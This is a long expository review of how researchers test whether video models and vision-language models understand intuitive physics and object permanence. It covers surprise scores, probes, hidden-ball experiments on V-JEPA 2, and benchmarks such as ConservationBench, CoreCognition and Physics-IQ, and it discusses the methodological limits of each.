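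This figure shouldn't be applied to Meta's models. The model it came from was right on only 44% of pairs by the whole-frame score and 47% by the local one, which is no better than chance. At that accuracy, many scores will be close enough to zero to change sign. By the end of training, the two scores disagreed on only about 11% of pairs, but the model's accuracy was still near 50%.

Among the better models, Meta's V-JEPA got about 68% on continuity with the whole-frame score and 73% with the local one, so its success did not depend on the background. A model trained on a different set of head-camera videos fell from about 80% to 54%. It ranks above V-JEPA on the whole-frame score but well below it on the local one.

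The local score is still affected by the fact that some things are harder to predict than others. In one IntPhys pair, three of the four models had a larger error for the possible video than for the impossible one exactly where the violation occurred. Xu and Cai suggest that this may be because only the possible video had a moving object there.

### Likelihood in video generators

Many video generators work from text and have no separate step for predicting the next frames from earlier ones, so V-JEPA's surprise score doesn't suit them. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, make use of how these generators learn instead. Most are diffusion models, which learn by taking videos mixed with random noise and estimating what the noise was. They do this best for videos that resemble their training data. The error in the estimate is therefore a rough guide to how probable a video is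 under the model:

loss = average of (actual noise − estimated noise)²

A lower loss means a higher likelihood, although the loss only bounds the likelihood. Yuan and colleagues add the same noise to a possible and an impossible video at ten strengths. They count an error whenever the possible video's loss is not lower than the impossible video's, so guessing gives an error rate of 50%.

Their 12 scenarios include colliding balls, a pendulum, cloth, water and shadows. In the impossible versions, a ball may bounce higher than gravity allows, or a shadow may appear with no object to cast it. Of the 12 generators they tested, Hunyuan had the lowest error rate, at 43.6%, and AnimateDiff had the highest, at 60.8%.

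Error rates on individual scenarios varied widely around the averages. Hunyuan was wrong on 22% of the pendulum pairs but 77% of the waving-flag pairs, where it usually favoured the impossible video. Yuan and colleagues suggest that some violations make a video simpler, and a flag that suddenly freezes may well be easier to model than one that ripples.

Many of these scenarios go beyond what infants are thought to know, but the researchers also ran their method on IntPhys. Hunyuan had the lowest error rate, at 30.5%, and the next best model's was 43.6%. V-JEPA's error rate was far lower, at 2%, though part of the difference may come from the method. A diffusion model processes the whole noisy video at once, so the test measures how typical the entire clip is rather than whether the ending follows from the beginning.

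One advantage of LikePhys over the V-JEPA tests is that it can be checked against what the models produce. People rated the physical realism of 120 videos from each generator. The ranking from those ratings had a correlation of 0.44 with the ranking from LikePhys, so the two put about 72% of pairs of models in the same order. The correlation is modest, but it suggests that these likelihoods are related to how a generator behaves. The method needs access to a model's noise estimates, so outside researchers can't use it on closed generators such as Google's Veo.

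### What a high score licenses

V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys is strong evidence that it can use what came earlier in a simple scene to predict how the scene will end, over a couple of seconds. The model must have learned to do this, because the matched videos contain the same frames and untrained networks score close to 50%. The result also shows that a system can pass such a test without having objects built in.

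However, a model can pass these tests without having the concept of an object. A model that had learned only Carey's rule, that a shape which disappears behind another usually comes out on the far side, would pass many tests of permanence and shape constancy. It could still fail tests of solidity, as V-JEPA did on GRASP, because the rule doesn't cover whether a ball can go through a wall. V-JEPA may not use such a rule, but one would explain its results at least as well as infant-like core knowledge does.

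To show that a model has learned solidity or support, researchers would need to find that its surprise is higher when a movement is impossible in one setting than when the same movement is possible in another. V-JEPA 2 failed the only test here that compared identical movements in this way.

A model with a high pairwise score may still fail to detect impossible events from its prediction error on a single video. A robot watching a room has no matched video for comparison, so it would need a fixed error threshold above which to react. When Hristov and colleagues set such a threshold for V-JEPA 2 using separate videos, it wrongly flagged about 69% of the clips showing possible events, including every clip in which the ball landed on the platform and stopped.

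## What models keep of an object they cannot see

A surprise score measures a model's error after the screen comes down to reveal an empty floor, but object permanence concerns the time when the ball is still hidden. The error could rise because the last frames do not fit the first ones, even if the model never represented the ball in between. So even the near-perfect IntPhys score in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* does not show whether the model represented objects while they were hidden. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's internal states.

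### What a probe can read

The usual tool is a probe. Researchers run labelled videos through a model whose parameters they keep fixed, and record the internal states at one layer, which is one of the model's successive stages of processing. They then train a small classifier to predict the label from those states and test it on new videos. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number h in the internal state by a weight w and adds up the results, plus a constant:

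score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + … + b

A score above zero might mean "impossible" and a score below zero "possible". A linear probe can compute very little itself, so if it succeeds, the information was already in the model in a simple form.

A more powerful probe can find information that is encoded in a more complex way, but it may also compute the answer itself. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of probe on the same models. The linear probe and a small neural network each received one average description of the whole clip. An attentive probe received a description of every part of the clip and could compare the parts. The test videos came from IntPhys 2 and from Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), a set of closely matched plausible and implausible videos.

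| | Linear probe | Small network | Attentive probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA on MVP | 47.5% | 87.7% | 95.0% |
| LTX-Video on MVP | 50.2% | 68.6% | 83.0% |
| V-JEPA on IntPhys 2 | 48.4% | 45.8% | 64.7% |
| VideoMAE on IntPhys 2 | 31.4% | 35.3% | 73.9% |

These scores are stricter than pairwise accuracy. On MVP, the probe must label both videos in a pair correctly. Independent random guesses would do this 25% of the time. On IntPhys 2, both possible videos in a set of four must score above both impossible ones. A random ranking would do this about 17% of the time.

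The choice of probe can reverse the ranking of models. LTX-Video, a video generator, scored highest on MVP with a linear probe and lowest with an attentive one. Anyone who reports that one model "encodes more physics" than another therefore has to specify the probe.

Punzo and colleagues also retrained the attentive probe on random labels. Its MVP score fell to between 9% and 17%, so it had not got its high score by memorising. But this control cannot show whether the model had detected the violations or the probe had learned to detect them from the model's description of the scene. The probe trained on the same families of scenes that appeared in the test, which would have made learning to do so easier. When the researchers shuffled the frames, the attentive probe's score for V-JEPA on MVP dropped by 23 points, but its score for the newer V-JEPA 2.1 on IntPhys 2 did not change. The probe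 can therefore hardly have depended on the order of events in IntPhys 2, though the scores on that benchmark are imprecise because only 51 sets of videos were left for testing.

Even a linear probe that is always right shows only that researchers can decode the information from the model's activations. The model may not use that information, just as the warehouse robot could represent a worker behind a shelf and still ignore the worker when planning its route.

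### Two versions of the hidden region

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested what V-JEPA 2 predicts about a hidden object. They first used films of magic tricks, in which the model's prediction error followed the amount of motion rather than the moments that people rated as surprising. Either the model had no expectation that the tricks violated, or prediction error was a poor way to detect one. To find out which was true, they needed to examine the model's prediction for the hidden region.

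They made simple animations of a ball moving along a row at constant speed. At a certain moment the ball either carries on or vanishes. The two versions are identical up to that moment, and afterwards they differ only inside the strip along which the ball travels. The test has four steps:

1. The encoder receives the video with the strip missing from that moment on. By then the ball has been in view for about half a second.
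2. The predictor fills in a description of the missing strip.
3. The encoder separately processes both complete versions, which gives one description of the strip with the ball and one without it.
4. For every 0.27 seconds of video, the researchers check which of the two descriptions the prediction is closer to, around the place where the ball should be.

They express the comparison as a signed distance:

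e = (distance to the empty version − distance to the version with the ball) ÷ distance between the two versions

If e is above zero, the prediction counts as containing the ball. The researchers hide the strip by withholding it from the model, much as V-JEPA's training does, so there is no screen in the picture.

A prediction might be closer to one version of a scene for reasons unrelated to the ball, so Xie and Alanwar repeated the test on scenes that never contained a ball. They also calculated how a model would score if it copied its last view of the ball into every later step. For the middle-sized of three V-JEPA 2 models, the table gives the share of 60 scenes in which the prediction was closer to the version with the ball.

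| Time since the ball was last visible | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| Same test, never any ball | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Copy of the last view | 98% | 100% | 92% | 58% | 8% |
| Stationary ball | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% | 25% |
| Same test, never any ball | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% | 2% |
| Copy of the last view | 92% | 80% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

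By the second step, none of the three models' predictions contained the moving ball. In the middle-sized model, the ball's size made little difference. A stationary ball stayed in the predictions longer, but from about half a second on, the middle-sized model's predictions contained it in only 41% of scenes on average, and the other two models' predictions in about 15%. All three models would have done better by repeating their last observation unchanged.

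Some of this loss may come from how V-JEPA 2 learns. Its training minimises absolute differences, so its best prediction is the median of the possible outcomes. If the ball has less than an even chance of being at a given spot, the best prediction for that spot is plain background, even if the ball must be somewhere nearby. This could explain why a moving ball disappears so quickly. It is a weaker explanation for a stationary ball, whose position is less uncertain.

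Some trace of the ball also remained in the prediction. On a scale where 0 is the empty version and 1 is the version with the ball, the prediction for a moving ball was at 0.43 after half a second and 0.33 after three seconds, compared with about 0.14 in scenes that never had a ball. When the ball had rolled out of the picture just before the strip went missing, the value was close to that for scenes with no ball, so the trace reflects a ball at that position and not just a memory of having seen one. Both moving-ball values are below 0.5, so a system that acted on whichever version was closer would still treat the strip as empty.

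### What else is in view

How long a model retains the hidden ball depends on how much of the surrounding scene it receives. The main test leaves the rest of every frame visible, whereas V-JEPA 2's training hides about 90% of it. Xie and Alanwar therefore ran a version closer to training. They removed one block of the picture from every frame, along with a random 90% of the remaining background, and the ball approached the missing block for about two seconds. The middle-sized model kept the ball in at least 87% of scenes for 1.1 seconds after it entered the block. The other two models still lost it within 0.3 seconds.

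Xie and Alanwar hypothesise that the predictor normally fills a gap from what surrounds it in the same frame, and uses earlier frames only when little of those surroundings is available. Another of their results fits this hypothesis. When they made the ball visible again in the last four frames, the prediction changed only in the step right next to those frames, and the ball stayed missing from the rest of the gap. But a predictor they trained further on synthetic scenes with whole-clip masks kept a moving ball for 1.6 seconds, which counts against the hypothesis because such masks also leave the surroundings in place.

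### The ball in the box

In a harder version, an opaque box closes over the ball, either stays put or moves along the row, and then opens. The box stays visible throughout, so there is little doubt about where the ball should be. When a moving box opened after half a second, the model's prediction for its interior contained the ball in 5% of scenes, and in none after two seconds. When the box stayed put, the prediction contained the ball in between 3% and 17% of scenes.

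The encoder carries the missing information. When it is given a complete video with a ball in view, a linear probe of its output always detects the ball, even when the ball is only a few pixels wide. For three and a half seconds after the box closes, a probe can still tell from the encoder's representation of the box whether there is a ball inside, with 91–100% accuracy. However, the encoder processes all the frames of a clip together, so its representation of the closed box can draw directly on earlier frames in which the ball was visible, without having to hold the ball in memory from one moment to the next.

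The same experiment also shows how a probe can mislead researchers. When Xie and Alanwar applied the encoder's own probe to the predictor's output, it detected the ball in the newly opened box in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none later. When they trained a fresh probe on the predictor's output, it distinguished scenes with a ball in the box from control scenes at least 99% of the time. The output therefore depended on whether there had been a ball, but the difference was not the pattern the encoder uses to represent one. If they had used only the fresh probe, they could easily have concluded that the predictor still represented the ball.

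The encoder also failed with real hands. Xie and Alanwar added a coin to films of open palms that then closed. A probe detected the coin from the encoder's representation of the hand with 75–89% accuracy while the palm was open, but only 56–59% once it had closed. The finding that the encoder keeps a hidden object while the predictor loses it may therefore apply only to simple animated boxes.

### Cosmos and VideoMAE

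VideoMAE, which fills in missing pixels, kept almost nothing of the hidden ball. Its large version reconstructed the biggest ball for 0.3 seconds after it was hidden, and the base versions did not reconstruct it at all.

Cosmos predicts a video piece by piece from what came before, so the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to a ball and to an empty space when the box opened. They measured memory as the change in log-probability relative to a control scene. When the box stayed still, the evidence for the ball was 20.7 units higher than in the control after one second and 18.7 units higher after two. When the box moved, the evidence was 2.7 units lower than in the control after one second and 10.3 units lower after two. Cosmos therefore retained a hidden object that stayed in place but not one carried away in a moving box.

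These figures use a control in which the ball leaves the picture as the box closes. When Xie and Alanwar used a control with no ball, Cosmos appeared to remember the ball in the moving box too, with a gain of about 20 units. Having seen a ball made Cosmos treat a ball as more likely when the box opened, whether or not the ball had gone into the box. The test used 30 scenes per condition and a lower resolution than Cosmos was trained on, so the difference between still and moving boxes needs to be replicated.

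### Training the missing expectation

V-JEPA 2 can learn to keep predicting a ball that is hidden. Xie and Alanwar trained only the predictor, for 3,000 steps, on animations in which a ball enters a box that later opens. Afterwards the prediction contained the ball in every test scene, for still and moving boxes and for delays of up to three seconds, and almost never in the control scenes. The training animations looked like the test, so a perfect score is unsurprising, but the score was still 85–97% when they put the box in front of natural video. The new expectation was also rigid, since the trained predictor kept predicting a ball in a hidden strip for much of the gap even when the end of the clip showed that the strip was empty.

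The same training raised pairwise accuracy on IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%. The gain looks like evidence that IntPhys measures object permanence, so Xie and Alanwar tried three other kinds of training that left out the practice with boxes.

| Training added to V-JEPA 2 | IntPhys | Ball in a closed box | Moving ball after 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 0–17% | 3% |
| Balls hidden in boxes | 93.3% | 100% | not reported |
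| Moving objects, no box practice | 94.3% | 0–30% | 88% |
| Objects that never move | 93.8% | 0–30% | 18% |
| Objects that jump about at random | 88.7% | 0–30% | 58% |

Training without the boxes raised the IntPhys score as much as training with them, but left the model unable to keep track of a ball hidden in a box. Training on objects that never move raised the score almost as much as training on moving objects, but left the model much worse at keeping track of a moving ball. Even scenes in which every object jumped to a random place in each frame produced about half the gain. Much of the improvement may have come from practice with computer-made scenes in general.

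The ranking of these results depends on how the researchers calculate surprise. When they took the lowest surprise over several context lengths, training on still objects no longer scored higher than training on jumping ones (90.6% against 91.0%). Under their version of that rule, the original model scored 70%, well below the scores Meta reports for V-JEPA models. The exact ranking is therefore uncertain, but under both rules a model could gain many points on IntPhys without learning to expect a ball to stay in its box. The gains did not carry over to IntPhys 2, where the model trained with boxes stayed between 51% and 54%.

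After 16,000 further steps of ordinary V-JEPA training on natural video, the smallest model kept representing a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds after it was hidden, so latent prediction itself does not cause the released model's weakness. The model still lost track of a stationary ball. When the researchers added masks that hid a region from partway through the clip onwards, the model instead froze a moving ball where it had last been visible. Neither behaviour amounts to a general expectation that objects continue to exist, which would cover both moving and stationary balls.

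### Physical information inside video generators

A generator turns random noise into a video over many small steps, so it has no internal states for a video that somebody else filmed. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* dealt with this by running the process backwards, from a finished test video towards the noise that would have produced it, and recording the generator's internal states on the way. It then trained linear probes on those states to judge whether each video was possible.

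Probes on WAN, the best of the three generators, classified 81.3% of single videos correctly, averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71.4% for probes on a V-JEPA 2 encoder. Before a generator processes a video, a separate network compresses it, and probes on that compressed version scored 50%, no better than guessing. The generator must therefore have put the information into a readable form itself, although its training only required it to remove noise. Linear probes also recovered the starting position and speed of a thrown ball with good accuracy.

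On IntPhys 2, where all the models did much worse, the generators had no overall advantage. This fits Punzo and colleagues' result for LTX-Video, which did about as well as the encoders with a linear probe. A ranking based on IntPhys and InfLevel does not seem to hold for more realistic scenes.

When the backwards method used 20 steps instead of 100, WAN's probe accuracy fell from 82% to 57%, even though the recovered noise still reproduced the original video with only a slight loss of quality. A good copy of the video therefore does not guarantee that the recorded states are those the generator would have gone through.

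To find out which parts of the generator matter for its output, the researchers added noise to one block at a time as it produced a video, then used the probes to judge the result. In WAN, disturbing the early blocks did the most harm, but the probes read physical plausibility best about two-thirds of the way through. So where information is easiest to read is a poor guide to where the generator depends on it. However, noise in an early block disturbs all later processing, so the harm may have little to do with physics in particular. The researchers describe their results as correlational.

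### Changing the internal states

A better way to test whether a model uses the information a probe reads is to change that information and see whether the model behaves differently. Two studies of video encoders partly do this.

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes at every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy on IntPhys videos stayed near 50% in the early layers, then rose sharply to about 85–95% a third of the way through the network. Probes could first read a ball's direction of motion at the same depth. A physics engine would use the same record of an object's motion for both tasks, but the models' internal states encoded the two kinds of information in directions almost at right angles to each other. Joseph and colleagues take this as evidence that the encoders do not work like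 a physics engine.

They then interfered with attention, the mechanism that passes information between parts of the video. In the layers where physics became readable, they blocked attention to nearby parts and measured how well probes still worked.

| Attention blocked | IntPhys | Motion direction (1 is perfect) | Recognising still images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 0.97 | 33.7% |
| Nearby in space | 62.2% | 0.93 | 33.5% |
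| Nearby in time | 51.9% | 0.83 | 30.3% |
| Nearest in both | 61.7% | 0.14 | 33.1% |

Image recognition barely suffered, so the interference did not just damage the encoder as a whole. Blocking attention to nearby moments reduced the IntPhys result to about chance but left direction fairly readable. Blocking attention to the nearest parts in both space and time made direction almost unreadable but reduced the IntPhys result less. This supports the view that the IntPhys result and the direction reading depend on partly different information. The experiments give good causal evidence about how the encoder makes physical information readable, but not that V-JEPA 2's predictor uses that information, because every outcome was a probe's reading.

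The same limit applied when they tried to steer the model. Pushing the internal state along a single direction hardly changed the motion a probe read from it, leaving errors of more than 80 degrees. Pushing it along dozens of directions together brought the error below half a degree. Adjusting one internal quantity is therefore unlikely to correct a video model's representation of motion.

In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) reports a much simpler success. Alam trained a linear probe on layer 5 of a small VideoMAE model, where it judged whether IntPhys videos were possible with 70% accuracy, and then added the probe's weights to the model's internal states. A large enough shift in one direction made every video count as impossible, and a shift in the opposite direction made every video count as possible.

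The trouble is that the "judgment" was the reading of that same probe. If w stands for the probe's weights, |w| for their overall size and α for the strength of the push, the arithmetic is:

new score = old score + α|w|

The score must rise for every video, whatever the weights represent, so a probe for the colour of the floor would have given the same result. Alam also found that pushes after layer 5 had no effect and concluded that physical plausibility is localised at or before that layer. But the probe was at layer 5, and a change in a later layer cannot affect an earlier one. A convincing experiment would have checked whether the pushes changed how VideoMAE filled in missing pixels. The paper also mislabels two of IntPhys's three blocks, so its comparison of "continuity" with "solidity" is really between shape constancy and continuity.

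### Detecting a violation and keeping an object

The probes in the generator study, and those that Punzo, Joseph, Alam and their colleagues trained to judge plausibility, all worked on complete clips, including the moment when the violation becomes visible. A probe can detect the violation from that moment even if the model kept no record of the object while it was hidden. In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) show that telling possible videos from impossible ones may take little memory. They used networks that process each frame separately and carry nothing over to the next. They measured how smoothly the networks' representations changed from frame to frame, and counted the video with the less regular changes as the impossible one. On IntPhys 2, four such networks scored between 58.8% and 61.7%, slightly above V-JEPA 2's 57.5%. Internò and colleagues also report 93.3% for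 a combination of the four, but this figure needs caution because four random guesses would include at least one right answer for 94% of pairs.

They also compared one network's signal with recordings of brain activity from 16 adults who watched objects pass behind a screen. In the adults, a brain signal that reflects how many objects a person is holding in mind stayed high while the objects were hidden. The network's signal fell to about zero while the objects were hidden, and differed between possible and impossible videos only once they reappeared.

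The hidden-object test is therefore the best evidence on permanence itself, and it counts against the released V-JEPA 2 models. The five-month-olds who watched the rotating screen expected a box to stay in place for several seconds, with the rest of the display in full view. The middle-sized V-JEPA 2 kept track of a hidden moving ball for about a second when most of the scene was missing, but lost track of it almost immediately when the scene was visible. If the model had a general expectation that objects persist, seeing more of the room should not have made it lose the ball sooner.

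This may also help explain how a model without that expectation can do well on IntPhys. A surprise test withholds every part of the later frames, so the predictor cannot copy from neighbouring parts of the same moment and must rely on earlier frames. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, the middle-sized model, which kept the ball when its surroundings were sparse, scored 84.2% on IntPhys. The smaller and larger models, which lost it, scored 61.4% and 54.2%. Three models are too few to establish the connection, and Xie and Alanwar do not explain why the models differ.

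All the main results on hidden balls come from one style of animation, with a single row and a single speed. Xie and Alanwar have not yet run the two-version test on films of real objects going behind real screens. They also did not test the version of V-JEPA 2 that Meta trained for planning actions, where losing track of a hidden object could do the most harm.

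## What models say and draw when tested

Many tests of object knowledge score only the answer or video a model produces, which is all most users see. These scores can overstate or understate the model's object knowledge. A model may have learned from text that pouring water doesn't change its amount, and repeat this whatever the video shows. It may also contain information that doesn't reach its output. For example, a probe could detect from V-JEPA 2's prediction whether a ball had gone into a box, although the prediction itself matched an empty box.

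### Has the amount changed?

Conservation is the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. Piaget made it famous with tasks such as watching someone pour water from a wide glass into a narrow one. Children solve such tasks reliably only from late childhood, so a model that fails them could still have an infant's concept of an object. But the tasks can show whether a model follows what happens to the things in a video.

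In standard conservation tasks, the amount never changes, so a model can get full marks by always answering "the same". This may explain an early result from *Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation without Understanding More-or-Less* (Luo, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), in which models did well when someone transformed a liquid or a solid but often failed questions about length and number.

*Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) closed this loophole with a test called ConservationBench. It has 192 videos in which an amount stays the same and 192 matched videos in which it changes. In one pair, both videos begin with two equal rows of coins. In the first, a hand spreads out one row, which makes it look longer. In the second, the hand also adds a coin. Each time, the model has to say whether the rows end with the same number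 of coins, the upper row has more or the lower row has more.

A model that always answers "the same" never gets both videos right, because that answer is correct only for the first. A model that guesses at random gets both right 11% of the time. To do better, a model has to use what differs between the videos.

The researchers tested 112 vision-language models. Most scored between 40% and 80% when the amount stayed the same, but only between 10% and 40% when it changed. Models that did better on one type of question tended to do worse on the other (a correlation of −0.51), as one would expect if they differed mainly in how readily they answered "the same". 82 models scored below 10% on the strict measure, which requires both answers in a pair to be right. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above a third. Six people who answered a sample of the questions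 got 98% right.

A model could pass the coin videos without following the change, by counting the coins in the last frame. A model that fails them may be bad at counting. The volume videos are a better test, because the heights of liquid in two differently shaped glasses don't show which holds more unless the model has seen the pouring.

Control tests help explain the errors. When the researchers replaced every frame with a blank white image, 62 of the models answered "the same" between 71% and 86% of the time. With real videos in which the amount stayed the same, they were right only about 60% of the time. The wording of the question therefore led models towards "the same", and seeing the video often led them away from that answer even when it was correct. Models still favoured "the same" when the researchers added "I don't know" as an option.

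The researchers gave the models 3, 5, 7, 9 or 16 frames from each video and found that more frames didn't consistently improve the answers. Frames that people had picked as important were no better than evenly spaced ones, and for volume and size they were worse. Wording that described the change as a continuous process helped slightly with number and length, while asking for step-by-step reasoning made those answers worse. Twelve models also received an explicit definition of conservation but still missed most of the changes.

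This is the clearest case of a model that can state a rule but doesn't apply it to what it sees. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using more than 3,300 questions with numerical answers about motion and size in videos. The models relied more on what they had memorised about the world than on the video and text they were given.

The models tested on ConservationBench date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced the three best. The paper's title says that vision-language models "cannot" reason about physical transformation, which is too strong a claim about models released since then.

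### Twelve abilities

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, cast a wider net. Their CoreCognition benchmark has 1,503 questions about images and videos, covering 12 abilities that range from object permanence to tool use. In a typical permanence question, a ball goes under one of several cups, someone shuffles the cups, and the model has to choose the one with the ball. The published version, from 2025, covers 230 models. These are some of the scores:

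| | People | OpenAI's o1 | GPT-4o | InternVL3-78B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 88% | 57% | 53% | 74% |
| Continuity | 79% | 64% | 63% | 61% |
| Intuitive physics | 92% | 75% | 59% | 57% |
| Taking another's perspective | 92% | 55% | 43% | 74% |
| Understanding intentions | 82% | 88% | 85% | 35% |
| Tool use | 92% | 98% | 97% | 92% |
| All 12 abilities | 87% | 75% | 69% | 68% |

The researchers conclude that models do worst on the abilities that humans acquire first. This fits the results for o1 and GPT-4o fairly well, but not those for InternVL3-78B, which did much better on permanence and perspective than on intentions. The conclusion also depends on which abilities count as early. The benchmark follows Piaget's stages and places understanding intentions in the last stage, although infants of about six months treat a reach as aimed at a particular toy. o1 and GPT-4o did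 better than people on intentions, so if intentions counted as early, these models would have done better than people on one of the early abilities.

Larger models tended to score higher overall, but on seven of the nine abilities classed as early, scores rose significantly less with size than on the later ones. Perspective-taking scores fell as models got larger, perhaps because larger models were more likely to answer from the camera's point of view. Models trained to reason at length before answering had no clear advantage over similar models without that training.

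To test whether correct answers came from understanding, the researchers altered 45 of the items so that the same question had the opposite answer, a method they call concept hacking. One original item shows a bridge that seems to narrow with distance. A model could answer correctly because it corrects for perspective, or because it has learned the usual answer from many similar pictures. In an altered version, the bridge really narrows, so the usual answer is wrong.

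Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered items, which suggests that they relied on the usual answer. Others did the reverse, probably because they took appearances at face value, which gives the right answer when the bridge does narrow. Most models did better than chance on both versions but worse than people, and almost none did equally well on both. Larger models were no less prone to the shortcut. The test has only 45 pairs spread over the 12 abilities, so it can't show which concepts a given model lacks.

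The same benchmark also has evidence of the opposite error, where a model can do a task but answers wrongly. When the researchers put a short description of the relevant concept before each question, average accuracy rose by more than 6 percentage points, while most other prompts made little difference. At least some of the wrong answers must therefore have come from models not applying the right concept unprompted. Describing the concept did not help in the same way on ConservationBench, so missing cues can't explain all the wrong answers.

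### Trouble with seeing

A model can't apply a rule about a ball if it loses track of which ball is which. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested such basic skills with 388 questions of 22 types, including finding a matching shape and following a tangled line from one end to the other. The best model tested in the study in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, compared with 94.1% for adults. In a smaller pilot test, Gemini scored about 20 points below six-year-olds. On questions about which items were joined by lines, it got 13% right and GPT-5.2 got 32%.

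Models may do poorly partly because they have to answer in words. A person can trace a tangled line with a finger but would find it hard to describe the route. Chen and colleagues therefore made a version with 280 questions in which image and video generators draw the answer on the picture, such as by tracing the line. The generators showed promise on some tasks that were difficult for models answering in words, especially following lines, but their results were inconsistent.

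A low score on BabyVision is a reason to check that a model could see what happened before drawing conclusions from its wrong answer to an object permanence question. The score is no evidence against core knowledge, because BabyVision doesn't test whether models understand that objects persist or block one another.

*A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (2025) applies the matched-pair design on a much larger scale, with 55,000 multiple-choice questions. The videos show robots at work, people's everyday activities and scenes from intuitive physics tests. Each video is paired with one that looks much the same and has the same question but the opposite answer, and the model must get both right. Krojer and colleagues, who built the benchmark, report that people scored 92.9% and the best open model of mid-2025 scored 40.2%, where guessing would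 give 25%. The best probe that Punzo and colleagues trained on these videos scored much higher, but the probe's task doesn't involve understanding a question, so the scores aren't comparable.

Vision-language models have also done poorly when asked about impossible events directly, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did on IntPhys 2.

### Continuing a real video

Researchers can test a video generator without asking it questions, by giving it the start of an event and comparing the video it produces with what really happened. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) built Physics-IQ for this purpose. They filmed 66 experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way, twice each from three angles. The experiments cover solid objects, liquids, light, heat and magnetism, so much of the test goes beyond what infants are thought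 to know.

The generator receives either the first three seconds or the last frame of them, usually with a text description, and produces the next five seconds. Three of the four measures compare where things move in the real and generated videos. The simplest one is:

overlap = area with movement in both videos ÷ area with movement in either video

The others take into account when and how much each area moves, and how far the colours differ. Even two real recordings of the same experiment don't match perfectly, so the second take sets the scale. A score of 100% means that the generated video is as close to the first take as the second take is.

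The best of the original models, which date from 2023 and 2024, scored 29.5%. A model's score had almost no relation to how realistic its videos looked. Both results have influenced how researchers think about video generators, so it matters whether the test measures understanding of physics.

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) checked the 198 videos used for scoring and found problems in many of them. In 69 cases, the text description was wrong or left out something important. One description mentioned a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck but not whether it reached the duck, and in one model's video the ball stopped short. In 59 cases, the real recording contained movement that was not part of the physical effect under test. Some of this movement came from the apparatus, such as a rotating platform, and was predictable, but some happened by chance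 and no model could have anticipated it.

They corrected these problems, rewrote the descriptions to suit each model, gave every experiment equal weight and tested six newer models in April 2026. Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, and P-Video from fourth to last. Sora 2 gained the most, largely because the new descriptions stopped it from moving the camera. A moving camera shifts everything in the picture, so the original test had penalised Sora 2 for camera movement rather than for how it drew objects. The test date also matters, because Sora 2 scored notably worse in April 2026 than under the same name in October 2025.

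### Training generators on hidden objects

Physics-IQ gives one score for many kinds of physics. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) focus on permanence and solidity, and also try to teach them to models. They wrote 150 programs that produce short animations, many based on infant experiments. In the permanence scenes, an object passes behind a screen, is covered by a moving screen, or goes into a container that may then move. In the solidity scenes, objects reach a barrier, lose their support or collide.

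Each animation lasts five seconds. A video generator receives the first half, which ends before the main event, along with a text description. It has to produce the second half. In one scene, three cups sit on a turntable and a ball goes under the front one. The turntable then makes half a turn. The correct video shows someone lifting the cup that is now at the back. In Seedance 2.5's video, the table turned correctly, but someone lifted the cup at the front, which was not the one the ball went under.

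The researchers made 10,000 versions of each scene, 1.5 million in all, and used an earlier rendering of them to train a version of Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano that they call PWM-WROP. They compared it with 13 other generators, including several from the second half of 2026. Twenty people chose the better video from each pair they were shown, without knowing which model had made which. The researchers used these choices to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess, with an average of 1,500.

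| September 2026 | Rating | What the model does with the first half |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 Prime | 1,724 | Makes a new version of the whole event |
| MiniMax H3 | 1,724 | Makes a new version of the whole event |
| PWM-WROP | 1,680 | Continues it |
| Seedance 2.5 | 1,650 | Makes a new version of the whole event |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 1,493 | Repaints it |
| Grok Imagine | 1,457 | Continues it |
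| MAGI-1 | 1,248 | Continues it |

Among the four models that continue a video in the ordinary sense, PWM-WROP came first by more than 220 points. With a lead that large, people should prefer its video to the runner-up's about 78% of the time. People favored its videos even though the picture was much less sharp than its competitors'.

This result doesn't establish that the training taught the model object permanence, for three reasons. The test scenes came from the same 150 programs as the training scenes, so the model had already trained on each situation thousands of times. The researchers left the original Cosmos3-Nano out of the comparison, so they didn't directly measure what the training added. And the raters judged permanence together with natural motion and fit to the text. Xie and Alanwar ran a stricter test when they trained V-JEPA 2 on balls in boxes, and the new expectation did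 not carry over to IntPhys 2.

The ratings also provide little evidence about permanence in some of the other models. Half of the 14 models, including Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, can only repaint the frames they receive, so they can't show what happens next. A poor rating for such a model reflects how the researchers had to use it. The ratings also only compare models with one another, so they don't measure the share of videos in which an object vanished or passed through a wall.

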